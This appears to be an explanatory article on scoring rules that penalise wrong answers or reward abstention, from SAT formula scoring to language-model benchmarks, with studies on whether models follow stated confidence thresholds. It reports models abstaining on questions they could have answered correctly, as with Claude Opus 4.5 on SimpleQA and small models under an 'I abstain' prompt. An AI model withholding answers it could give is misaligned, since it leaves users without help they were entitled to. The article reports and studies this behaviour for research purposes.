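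| Pass the 50 uncertain replies to a person | 270 | 30 | 270 | 240 | 180 | 0 |
| Pass every reply to a person | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty of 1, the grader should still give a verdict on the uncertain replies, since 60% is above the threshold of 50%. With a penalty of 3 it should pass them on. At 9 the threshold is exactly 90%, so even the confident verdicts earn nothing on average. (The table charges the same for both kinds of mistake, although missing a harmful reply usually costs more than flagging a harmless one.)

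Chow's rule relies on the probabilities being right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on classifying remote-sensing images, shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Under a penalty of 3, the expected gain at 90% confidence is 0.6 points per answer. If the model is overconfident and only 60% of those answers are right, it loses an average of 0.6 points per answer.

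A test can also reward abstention instead of penalising errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention *t* and a wrong answer 0. Subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives 1, 0 and −*L*, where *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). These are the scores of a test that deducts *L* points for an error, so the two schemes rank models identically and have the same best policy. With *t* = 0.75, a model should answer only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right.

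People may not treat the two schemes as equivalent, because they often dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain. *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* describes three experiments on how the framing of a scoring rule affects guessing. Participants said how certain they would need to be before answering.

### Penalties in school examinations

Examiners have long penalized wrong answers, a practice called formula scoring. The usual formula for a question with *k* options deducts 1/(*k* − 1) of a point for a wrong answer. With five options, the penalty is 1/4 and the threshold is (1/4)/(5/4) = 1/5, which is the chance that a blind guess is right. A candidate who can rule out even one option is above the threshold.

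| Wrong options ruled out | Chance of a right guess | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0 |
| One | 25% | 0.06 |
| Two | 33% | 0.17 |
| Three | 50% | 0.38 |

The formula therefore corrects for blind guessing more than it deters it. According to Frary's teaching module *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, the instructions normally tell candidates to guess if they can rule out at least one option, and otherwise to omit the question. Candidates who ignore this and guess blindly lose nothing on average.

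The SAT, an American college entrance exam, used the quarter-point penalty for many years. *SAT overhaul to make essay optional, end penalty for wrong answers* (Los Angeles Times, 2014) reported that the College Board would drop it from 2016. According to Inside Higher Ed, the penalty had led students to play "strategy games" about when they had ruled out enough options to guess. The University of Delaware's *Meet the new SAT* said the new test had four options per question instead of five, and advised students never to leave a question blank.

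EdSurge's *Do New SAT Scoring Rules Reward Guessing* (2014) quotes the journalist Walt Hickey, who objected that the change adds statistical noise to the scores by encouraging guesses. But the old penalty reduced this noise only if students left questions blank. If every student answers all *n* questions, a student with *R* right answers gets a formula score of (*kR* − *n*)/(*k* − 1), which ranks students in the same order as *R*.

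In *To Guess or Not to Guess* (1993), Budescu and Bar-Hillel show that a rational candidate who wants the highest expected score never does worse by answering a question than by omitting it, so the penalty for wrong answers gives such a candidate no reason to omit. The penalty mainly affects candidates who dislike risk, misjudge how much they know or have some other goal. Budescu and Bar-Hillel find that good instructions for these candidates are very hard to write. They recommend counting only right answers, because the best strategy is then obvious and candidates' attitudes to risk matter less.

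The experiments differ on how much the penalty hurts cautious candidates. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, participants took a test of practice questions from SAT II history exams. Everyone answered every question when wrong answers carried no penalty. With a penalty, women skipped significantly more questions than men, although both groups knew the material equally well and were equally confident. People who skipped questions did worse than others with the same knowledge.

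Perrone and Funk (2016), in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, randomly varied which questions carried a penalty on a real microeconomics exam taken by more than 500 students at a Spanish university. Women outscored men on both parts of the exam, and by more on the part with penalties. Risk-averse students answered differently but did not score lower overall.

Some psychometricians preferred the penalty. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, considered it implausible that candidates either know an answer or guess at random. Lord found formula scoring clearly superior under a different assumption, but called for experiments to test it.

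The case for accuracy scoring is stronger for students than for language models. An examiner wants to measure what a student knows, and nobody will act on the student's wrong answers. People do act on a model's answers, so a model that learns to guess from a test may do harm outside it.

### Two models on SimpleQA

OpenAI's comparison of two of its own models shows how much the penalty can matter. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues reported how often GPT-5-thinking-mini and the older o4-mini were right, were wrong or abstained on SimpleQA. This is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as in which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. The scores below, in points per 100 questions, are calculated from those rates.

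| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | *L* = 0 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| A model that always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On accuracy, o4-mini leads by two points. The scores are equal when 22 − 26*L* = 24 − 75*L*, or *L* = 2/49 ≈ 0.04. The ranking reverses once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 4% of the credit for a right one. The exact crossing point is uncertain because the published rates are rounded, but it is certainly low.

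Both models score below zero once the penalty for a wrong answer reaches 1, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. A model outscores one that always abstains only if its accuracy on the questions it answers is above the threshold. GPT-5-thinking-mini is right on 22 of the 48 questions it answers, or 46%, and o4-mini is right on 24% of those it answers. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstains far more often than o4-mini, but it still answers too many questions incorrectly to meet the 50% threshold.

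Kalai and colleagues later ran a similar comparison between GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. They added a condition in which they stated in the question that only right answers would earn credit and asked for a best guess.

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, scoring not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
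| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini in accuracy once it was told that wrong answers carried no penalty. Its lower accuracy in the first condition therefore came from abstaining, not from having less knowledge. With the instruction, it answered about 62 more questions in every 100 but got only about 6 more right. If most of the extra answers were to questions it had previously skipped, skipping them was the right choice at any threshold above about 10%.

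### What benchmarks reward

Most of the tests that developers compete on use accuracy scoring. In a preprint, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards as they stood in June 2025, covering tasks such as science questions, mathematics, following instructions and fixing software. They reported that nine of the ten give no credit for "I don't know". On the programming benchmark SWE-bench, for example, admitting that a bug is too hard to fix earns the same score as submitting a patch that fails.

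The exception is WildBench, in which a language model scores replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Even there, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6, so an honest abstention could score below a partly invented answer. Several of the other benchmarks also use language models to check answers, and these models sometimes accept wrong answers, which slightly increases the incentive to bluff.

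The survey is small and covers only headline leaderboards. One of them belongs to HELM, a large evaluation framework that also includes a social bias test in which "I don't know" is often the right answer. Some newer tests penalise errors. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) cites an index called AA-Omniscience with an error penalty of 1, on which only three of 36 models scored above zero. Anthropic used the same penalty in a "net score" it reported for Claude Opus 4.6. But tests like these have little influence if developers choose models mainly by their accuracy on other benchmarks.

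An experiment by Kalai and colleagues shows how this could discourage a useful improvement. They had four models answer each SimpleQA question twice and then judge whether the two answers agreed. If the answers disagreed, the model abstained. The questions did not mention the scoring.

| Model | Accuracy: before → after | Score with *L* = 1: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 |
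| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 |

The consistency check lowered the accuracy of all four models but raised their scores under a penalty of 1. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check. The experiment doesn't show that any developer has done so, or how much of the guessing in current models comes from this kind of selection.

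### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, in which the question includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. For example, if a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident. (Their preprint mistakenly gives the penalty for this threshold as 2.) They want developers to add such instructions to the main benchmarks instead of creating more separate tests of hallucination.

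Stated penalties have a precedent in human exams. India's JEE and NEET entrance exams penalise wrong answers, as the SAT once did, and candidates know the rules before they start. A language model usually isn't told the rules. If a test applies an unstated penalty, a developer has to guess the threshold, and a model that suits one threshold will score lower than a different model at another. With a stated threshold, a single model can in principle be best at every threshold, by answering more freely when the penalty for errors is small and less freely when it is large.

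The preprint calls this ability behavioural calibration. Evaluators can test it by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the shares of right and wrong answers, without asking the model to state a probability. (How well models actually respond to stated penalties is a separate question.)

With open rubrics, the consistency check no longer hurt any of the four models, even when the penalty was zero. In the zero-penalty condition, however, Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a prompt that asked the model to pick the better of its two answers. The comparison therefore shows that a method can adapt to known scoring rules, but not that the original check improves accuracy.

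One objection is that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a model a question, so a model could learn to follow the stated rubric in tests and still guess freely in ordinary conversations. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated rubric are closer to real use. Such tests could also measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be, which tests with a stated rubric leave out.

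The right penalty also varies with the situation. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift, and overstating that limit is worse than understating it. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't quantify the differences. Kalai and colleagues argue that the stated thresholds can be somewhat arbitrary, or even random, because the aim is to test whether the model adjusts to them. This approach is reasonable for comparing models, but developers need another way to choose a threshold when the user gives none.

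Right, wrong and abstain are also too few categories for a rubric. A model can leave out a doubtful detail, ask what the user meant or say "I would guess", and none of these responses fits naturally into the three.

### One threshold or all of them

A test can avoid choosing a single threshold by using a strictly proper scoring rule. Schervish's result, that a proper score is a weighted sum of scores for decisions with different cut-offs, makes the connection exact. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, write out the score for each cut-off, which they call an elementary score. Applied to a model that answers only when its confidence *p* is above *t*, the elementary score charges

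- *t* if the model answers and is wrong;
- 1 − *t* if the model abstains but its answer would have been right;
- 0 otherwise.

When an abstention earns *t*, these penalties equal the score the model loses compared with someone who knew in advance whether its answer was right. That person would answer and earn 1 if the answer was right, and abstain and earn *t* if it was wrong.

The Brier score is twice the average of these penalties over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For example, if the model is 60% confident and its answer is wrong, the penalty is *t* at every threshold *t* below 0.6. Adding up 2*t* from 0 to 0.6 gives 0.36, which is 0.6². If the answer is right, the penalty is 1 − *t* at every threshold above 0.6. Adding up 2(1 − *t*) from 0.6 to 1 gives 0.16, which is (1 − 0.6)².

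Accuracy scoring uses only the threshold at zero when a model can abstain. The model loses one point if it abstains when its answer would have been right, and loses nothing if it answers wrongly. When the model must give a yes-or-no verdict on whether a reply is harmful, accuracy tests the threshold at one half instead. That threshold applies to the probability that the reply is harmful, not the probability that the model's own answer is right. A strictly proper score tests every part of the range from zero to one.

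Suppose an evaluator using an open rubric picks a threshold at random for each question and tells the model what it is. If the model answers whenever its confidence is above the threshold, its average penalty is half the Brier score of that confidence. A test with many stated thresholds therefore measures much the same thing as a Brier score, although the model only answers or abstains. A test with thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90% is coarser and cannot distinguish a confidence of 55% from one of 70%.

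Ehm and colleagues recommend plotting the average elementary score at every threshold. If one forecaster has the lower penalty at every threshold, it is better under every proper score. If the curves cross, the ranking can depend on which proper score is used. The ranking of the two models on SimpleQA similarly depends on the threshold. When abstention earns *t*, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores 0.22 + 0.52*t* per question and o4-mini scores 0.24 + 0.01*t*. GPT-5-thinking-mini is ahead at every threshold above about 4%, but it is behind on accuracy, which gives no credit for abstention (*t* = 0).

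Some teachers have applied proper scores to exams, as Savage had hoped. *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (Bickel, 2010) describes multiple-choice exams in which students assign a probability to every option instead of ticking one. A student who has narrowed a question down to two options can then say so and get credit for it.

### When only first place counts

Even a strictly proper score encourages honesty only if the forecaster cares about the score itself. Many competitions reward only the forecaster with the best score. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with two forecasters and one event. The first believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second reports 90%. An honest report of 80% wins only if the event doesn't happen, which the first forecaster believes has a 20% chance. A report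 of 95% wins if the event happens, which they believe has an 80% chance.

The false report worsens the first forecaster's expected Brier score by (0.95 − 0.8)² = 0.0225, but quadruples its chance of winning the prize. Lichtendahl and Winkler showed in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007) that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1, so forecasters whose real beliefs are well calibrated can look overconfident.

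Contestants do this in practice. In 2017 Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, ran one on predicting American college basketball results. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, said he had modelled the other contestants' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five, rather than the one with the most accurate probabilities.

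A prize for first place can cancel the effect of an error penalty in the same way. Suppose two models are tied with one question left, the penalty is 3, and one model abstains. If the other abstains too, a coin toss decides the winner. If it answers with 60% confidence, it has a 60% chance of winning, so answering improves its chance at the prize even though 60% is below the 75% threshold set by the penalty. On a benchmark with thousands of questions, one lucky guess matters much less, but a developer whose model is slightly behind may still have reason to guess.

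Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly best. Such a rule has only finitely many possible winners, while a forecaster has infinitely many possible reports, so some different reports must lead to the same result. Their solution is a lottery in which better scores bring better odds. With two forecasters and one event, the first wins with probability

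½ + ½(*R*₁ − *R*₂),

where *R* is 1 minus the Brier score. In the example, an honest report of 80% gives the first forecaster a 50.5% chance by its own estimate, and a report of 95% gives it 49.4%. Honesty is now better, but the lottery is barely more selective than a coin toss. When there are many independent events, the organisers can hold a lottery for each and award the prize to whoever wins the most. The chance of picking the most accurate forecaster then approaches 100% as the number of events grows.

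### A leaderboard that counts abstentions

Ravikumar's paper, from September 2026, turns many of these ideas into a proposal for language-model leaderboards. It calls for four changes:

1. Benchmarks should score right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and publish the ranking at many thresholds.
2. They should report how often each model abstains.
3. They should break results down by type of question, and include questions that have no possible answer, such as asking for the current time when the model has no clock.
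4. They should report calibration measures, including a proper score for the model's stated confidence in the answers it gives.

The first change needs only one variable, *t*, because any sensible set of rewards for right answers, abstentions and errors can be rescaled to 1, *t* and 0. Ranking models at every *t* therefore covers all such sets, and users can read the table at the threshold that matches how they weigh errors against abstentions. Ravikumar applies this to published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024. Five of them appear below, with scores in points per 100 questions and ranks among all eight.

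| Model | Right | Wrong | Score with *L* = 1 (rank) | Score with *L* = 2 (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | −5.4 (1) | −53.5 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | −22.6 (6) | −83.4 (6) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | −7.2 (2) | −43.3 (3) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | −13.6 (4) | −32.9 (1) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | −14.5 (5) | −34.1 (2) |

GPT-4o was second on accuracy but sixth with a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 2, the two models that abstained on about three quarters of the questions came first and second. A model that never answered would have outscored all eight at both penalties. That result is correct for somebody facing those penalties, but it doesn't show which model knows more, so Ravikumar wants any single score reported with abstention rates and several thresholds. The models also didn't know the penalty when they answered, and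 might have behaved differently if they had.

The proper score has a similar problem. A model that answers only the easiest questions is likely to look better calibrated than one that answers everything, so Ravikumar says calibration figures are strictly comparable only between models that answer the same share of questions.

Rewarding abstention also creates new ways for a test to mislead. If the answer key is wrong, a model that sensibly abstains gets no more credit than it would for abstaining on a sound question. Ravikumar cites an estimate that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, contain errors. A model might also raise its score by abstaining more on questions in languages such as Swahili. That is appropriate if it knows less in Swahili, but unfair if it could answer those questions as well as the ones in other languages. The proposal is therefore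 to report accuracy and abstention rates for each group on questions of similar difficulty. Refusals to answer dangerous questions would stay in separate safety tests.

Ravikumar argues that reliable models require this kind of reform, but the evidence for that is weaker than the case for the scoring itself. Developers have already trained models to abstain more often without changing the main benchmarks, and Ravikumar only conjectures that such training leaves an important gap. The proposal is also limited to questions with short, checkable answers. In a long report or a conversation, a model's confidence may vary from sentence to sentence, and nobody has yet settled how to score an abstention there.

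## Whether language models follow a stated penalty for errors

An open rubric helps only if a model changes its behavior when the stated penalty changes. To do this, according to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), the model must treat abstention as a reply it can give, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold.

A wrong answer alone does not show why a model failed to abstain. Suppose the penalty is 3, so the threshold is 75%, and a model gives a wrong answer that had only a 60% chance of being right. The model may have answered without evaluating the option to abstain. It may have estimated its chance at 95%, or it may have estimated 60% and answered despite the threshold.

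Evaluators can't see the model's estimate of how likely it is to be right, but they can ask the same questions at several thresholds. If the estimates don't depend on the threshold, a model that follows it won't decline a question at 50% and then answer it at 90%, and the share of questions it answers won't rise as the threshold rises. Passing both checks proves little, though, because a model that abstains on everything also passes.

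### Four frontier models on SimpleQA

When Kalai and colleagues tried out their consistency check, they also tested whether frontier models respond to a stated scoring rule. In February 2026 they put the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the closed-rubric version, they didn't mention scoring. In the open-rubric version, they told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below a threshold of 50%, 75% or 90%, and stated how much credit an abstention would earn. When the penalty was zero, they told the model never to abstain. GPT-4.1 marked the answers.

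The table gives points per 100 questions before and after adding the check. When a model's two answers disagree, the check makes it abstain or, in the open-rubric version with no penalty, pick the better answer.

| Model | Closed, *L* = 0 | Open, *L* = 0 | Closed, *L* = 1 | Open, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 71 → 73 | 43 → 52 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 50 → 51 | 5 → 28 | 18 → 30 |
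| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 49 → 51 | 2 → 21 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 46 → 47 | 7 → 14 | 14 → 17 |

All four models scored better under a penalty of 1 when the question stated the penalty. Grok 4 gained 20 points from the stated rule alone, about as much as it gained from the check when the question didn't mention scoring. Claude Opus 4.5 also responded to the opposite instruction, never to abstain. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so it had been abstaining on many questions it could answer correctly.

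The models coped much worse with higher penalties. These are their open-rubric scores without the check, again in points per 100 questions, as Moon quotes them:

| Model | *L* = 3 | *L* = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −5 | −150 |
| GPT-5 | −31 | −134 |
| Grok 4 | −17 | −119 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −20 | −101 |

A model that always abstained would have scored zero, higher than all four models at both penalties. With a penalty of 9, a model needs nine right answers to offset each wrong one. Even with no right answers, Gemini 3 Pro must have been wrong on at least 17 questions in every 100 to score as low as it did, and Claude Opus 4.5 on at least 11.

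In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. That may be right, but a model with good estimates would get the same scores if it failed to compare those estimates with the threshold. The check raised scores at these penalties too, which suggests that the models could have extracted more information about their own reliability than they used. The four models ran on default settings, and the experiment wasn't a controlled comparison between them. Their developers have since released stronger models.

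### Naming abstention and raising the threshold

In a November 2026 study, Moon tried to separate the possible causes using four small models with public weights (OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B). Moon tested three checkpoints, or saved versions, of each model: one after fine-tuning on example answers, one after training on people's or models' preferences, and the final release. The 12 checkpoints answered 1,000 short factual questions, half from the trivia collection TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which covers both well-known and obscure subjects.

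Moon worded the rule as Kalai and colleagues did. On 500 of the questions, Moon also tested adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The average abstention rates were as follows.

| Prompt | No rule | *t* = 50% | *t* = 75% | *t* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule requires abstention to rise.

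Other changes of wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At a 75% threshold, stating the rule as point penalties gave an abstention rate of 24%, and two paraphrases gave 35% and 10%. A line that allowed the model to say "I don't know", with no threshold, gave 55%.

With the extra line, these models abstained on 92% of questions at a threshold of 90%, and just as often at 50%. An evaluator who tested them only at 90% might conclude that they were being suitably careful. On another set of 200 questions, from SimpleQA Verified, the final OLMo 3 checkpoint abstained 88% of the time at a threshold of 75%, without the extra line, and all 24 of its answers were wrong. A high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is following the threshold, because the model may be responding to the wording, and it may be answering the wrong questions.

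Without the extra line, the checkpoints also made decisions across five thresholds that no fixed set of estimates could explain, such as abstaining on a question at 50% but answering it at 90%. This happened on 13.5% of questions on average, with a range of 1.4% to 40.1%. Some of these inconsistencies could be noise, or the stated threshold could itself have changed a model's estimate.

With the extra line, inconsistent decisions nearly disappeared, so the flat 91–93% abstention rate could come from a model that assigns almost every answer less than a 50% chance of being right. Such low estimates would have some basis for the final OLMo 3 checkpoint, because when it had to guess on the questions it had declined at 50%, it was right only 32% of the time. But better estimates would have identified many questions worth answering.

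Abstention rates above 90% also can't rise much further. But four larger or different models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line in place, and raising the threshold from 50% to 90% still increased their abstention by at most 3.4 percentage points.

These rates depend on what counts as an abstention. Moon used a language model to mark the replies, and its labels matched hand-checked ones on 97% of a random sample. A simple rule that looked for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence found almost no abstentions by OLMo 2, Tulu 3 or SmolLM3 under the original wording, because these models usually hedged later in the reply. The extra line has a large effect however borderline replies are classified, but comparisons of which questions a model declined often depended on that classification.

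### When the model knows its probability

If a model ignores the threshold even when given the probability that its answer is correct, poor estimates can't be the whole explanation. To test this, Moon showed each checkpoint one of its own answers, a stated probability that the answer was correct, and the rule. The checkpoint then had to choose between giving the answer and abstaining. The test used 50 questions, with stated probabilities from 20% to 95%.

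A model that follows the rule should give an answer with a 70% chance of being right when the threshold is 50%, and withhold it when the threshold is 90%. At both thresholds, it should withhold an answer with a 20% chance and give one with a 95% chance. Moon measured how much less often models answered at the higher threshold when the chance of being right was 60% to 85%, and subtracted any reduction at 20%, 40% and 95%. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

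The final OLMo 3 checkpoint responded only weakly to changes in the threshold. Its cut-off, the stated probability at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain, was about 55%, 64% and 68% at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. The cut-off therefore rose by only 13 points when the threshold rose by 40. The model also shifted gradually from abstaining to answering as the stated probability rose, instead of switching at the cut-off.

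The test is less clear for Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 because they weighted their own assessment of the answer about as heavily as the probability in the prompt. OLMo 3 mostly relied on the stated probability, so its weak response is better evidence that it doesn't apply the threshold. The checkpoints did better in an abstract version with no question, averaging 0.18, with the Tulu 3 checkpoints between 0.30 and 0.51. Seeing a real answer seems to have made them more likely to give it, regardless of the threshold.

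Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 even with a real question, though on only 20 questions. But when they had to decide whether to give their own answers, with the extra line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. So a model can respond to a probability it is given and still make little use of the threshold when it must supply the probability itself.

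### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer could instead ask the model only for an answer and an estimate of the probability that it is correct, and have ordinary software compare that estimate with the threshold. Moon got the estimate by asking the model in a new conversation whether its answer was true or false and using the probability it gave to "true". This probability was far from calibrated, so Moon adjusted it using questions with known answers. The adjustment was similar to temperature scaling but used a more flexible curve.

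The external threshold compares with the "I abstain" line as follows, averaged over the 12 checkpoints. Gains are in points per 100 questions relative to a model that always abstains, with a right answer earning 1 point and an abstention earning *t*.

| Threshold | Method | Questions answered | Accuracy on those | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | "I abstain" line | 7% | 82% | 2.5 |
| 50% | External threshold | 46% | 71% | 9.2 |
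| 75% | "I abstain" line | 9% | 84% | 0.8 |
| 75% | External threshold | 17% | 82% | 1.2 |
| 90% | "I abstain" line | 8% | 81% | −0.5 |
| 90% | External threshold | 4% | 89% | 0.1 |

With the external threshold, the models answered fewer questions as *t* rose, which is inevitable when a fixed estimate is compared with a rising cut-off. The threshold's advantage was clear at 50%, within the margin of error at 75% and tiny at 90%. When Moon compared the two methods at the same number of answered questions, neither was clearly better at selecting which ones to answer. The external threshold seems to have done better at 50% mainly because it let the models answer many questions that were worth answering, while the extra line made them too cautious.

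A system that answered exactly the questions it would get right would have gained 23.7 points at 50%, so most of the possible gain was not achieved. Controlling the threshold better can't achieve the rest if the estimates don't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough.

The relabelling also did not always transfer well between datasets. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA with a threshold of 75%, the system answered 29% of the questions. It scored below a model that always abstains and about 7 points per 100 questions below the "I abstain" line. The same expressed confidence presumably meant a lower chance of being right on PopQA than on TriviaQA. When Moon fitted it on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, the system was too cautious, which did less harm. It beat the "I abstain" line by about 10 points at a threshold of 50% and showed no clear difference at 75%.

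In a separate test on OLMo 3 with a penalty of 3, unadjusted estimates scored −89 points per 100 questions. Relabelling them with 100 labelled questions raised the score to −4, and using 200 raised it to 2. Using all 2,540 raised it only to 4.

### Training a model to follow thresholds

Moon next tried to train OLMo 3 to follow the rule. Examples based on 2,276 TriviaQA questions trained the model to answer only when its relabelled estimate was above the stated threshold. Some prompts set a threshold of 50% or 90%, some had no rule, and others included an instruction never to abstain.

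The trained model didn't learn a general rule. It answered 31% of test questions at a threshold of 50%, 4% at 60%, 1% at 75% and 0% at 90%. But at 30%, where it should have answered the most, it answered only 17%. The choice of thresholds may be part of the reason, because at 90% only about 3% of the training examples called for an answer.

The learned caution was also fragile. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt at 75% raised the share of questions the model answered from 1% to about 93%. A developer who tested only the training prompt would have missed this.

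Training on four thresholds (30%, 50%, 70% and 90%) worked better. The model answered 64% of questions at the 30% threshold, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. It almost never made inconsistent decisions, and it scored better than always abstaining at 40% and 60%, which it hadn't seen in training. It still didn't do so at 75%, and the request for a short reply again made it answer 93% of the questions. It also failed a test that Moon had fixed beforehand, because its decisions at a new threshold matched the training rule for that threshold no better than the rule for a neighbouring one. This was a single training run with 50% more examples than before, so the improvement may not be due only to the extra thresholds.

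Training the model to state its relabelled confidence fared worse. In two of three runs, OLMo 3 learned to give 29% as its confidence for about 99% of its answers, which makes a threshold useless. Qwen2.5-7B did better in a single run on 500 questions. Training it to state its confidence and then applying a 75% threshold gave a score of 7 points per 100 questions under a penalty of 3. Training it to decide for itself whether to answer gave 9, against −5 before training. So some models can learn to make better decisions at a threshold they haven't seen, but these small experiments don't settle what larger models or reinforcement learning could achieve.

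### How other studies compare

Other researchers agree that language models depart from stated thresholds, but they disagree about whether models respond to them at all. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that models barely respond. Its test, RiskEval, asked ten models to either answer and state their confidence or abstain, with penalties of up to 100 for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

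The models' abstention rate and stated confidence barely changed as the penalty rose. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues then replaced the models' decisions with ones made by applying the correct threshold to their stated confidence. Each score is divided by 1 + *L* so that high penalties don't dominate the average. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, the average scores changed as follows:

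| Model | Own decisions | Threshold applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | −0.61 | −0.03 |

All ten models improved but still scored below zero. The threshold helped mainly by making them abstain, and a model that always abstained would have scored higher. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often estimate their uncertainty accurately but don't act on the estimate. This conclusion fits the easier tests better than this one, where Gemini 3 Flash gave an average confidence of 89% and was overconfident by about 50 points. On GPQA Diamond, where GPT-5-mini was much better calibrated, applying the threshold at high penalties raised its score from −0.18 to just above zero.

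Abstention rates stayed flat in RiskEval, unlike those of the frontier models in the SimpleQA experiment. Wang and colleagues stated a penalty and left the model to work out the threshold, but this difference is unlikely to matter much, since Kalai and colleagues got similar results with either wording in a small comparison. Model size may matter more, because most of the RiskEval models were smaller or cheaper versions. The RiskEval prompt also told models to provide their best answer, which may have discouraged them from using the option to abstain.

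Moon summarises three other studies that found some response to a stated penalty. *Causal evidence that language models use confidence to drive behaviour* (Kumaran et al., 2026) found that large models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%, where a model should answer almost any question it has a reasonable guess at. The frontier models on SimpleQA answered too often at a threshold of 90%. These results suggest that large models adjust in the right direction but not far enough, so they can abstain too often at low thresholds and answer too often at high ones.

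Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, refuse, or guess?*, told models the rewards and penalties for multiple-choice questions. Frontier models refused more often as the penalty grew, but not in the pattern that would earn the most points. The models did better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. This agrees with Moon's finding that models apply a threshold more readily in an abstract problem than in answering a real question.

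*I-CALM* (Zong et al., 2026) found that models responded much more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors, although the two can be mathematically equivalent. In Moon's wording, the threshold is the reward for abstaining, and raising it had almost no effect. Moon suggests that models respond to whether abstaining earns a reward but respond little to the reward's size. That would also explain why a single line about abstaining can have such a large effect.

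### Current models on a benchmark that penalises errors

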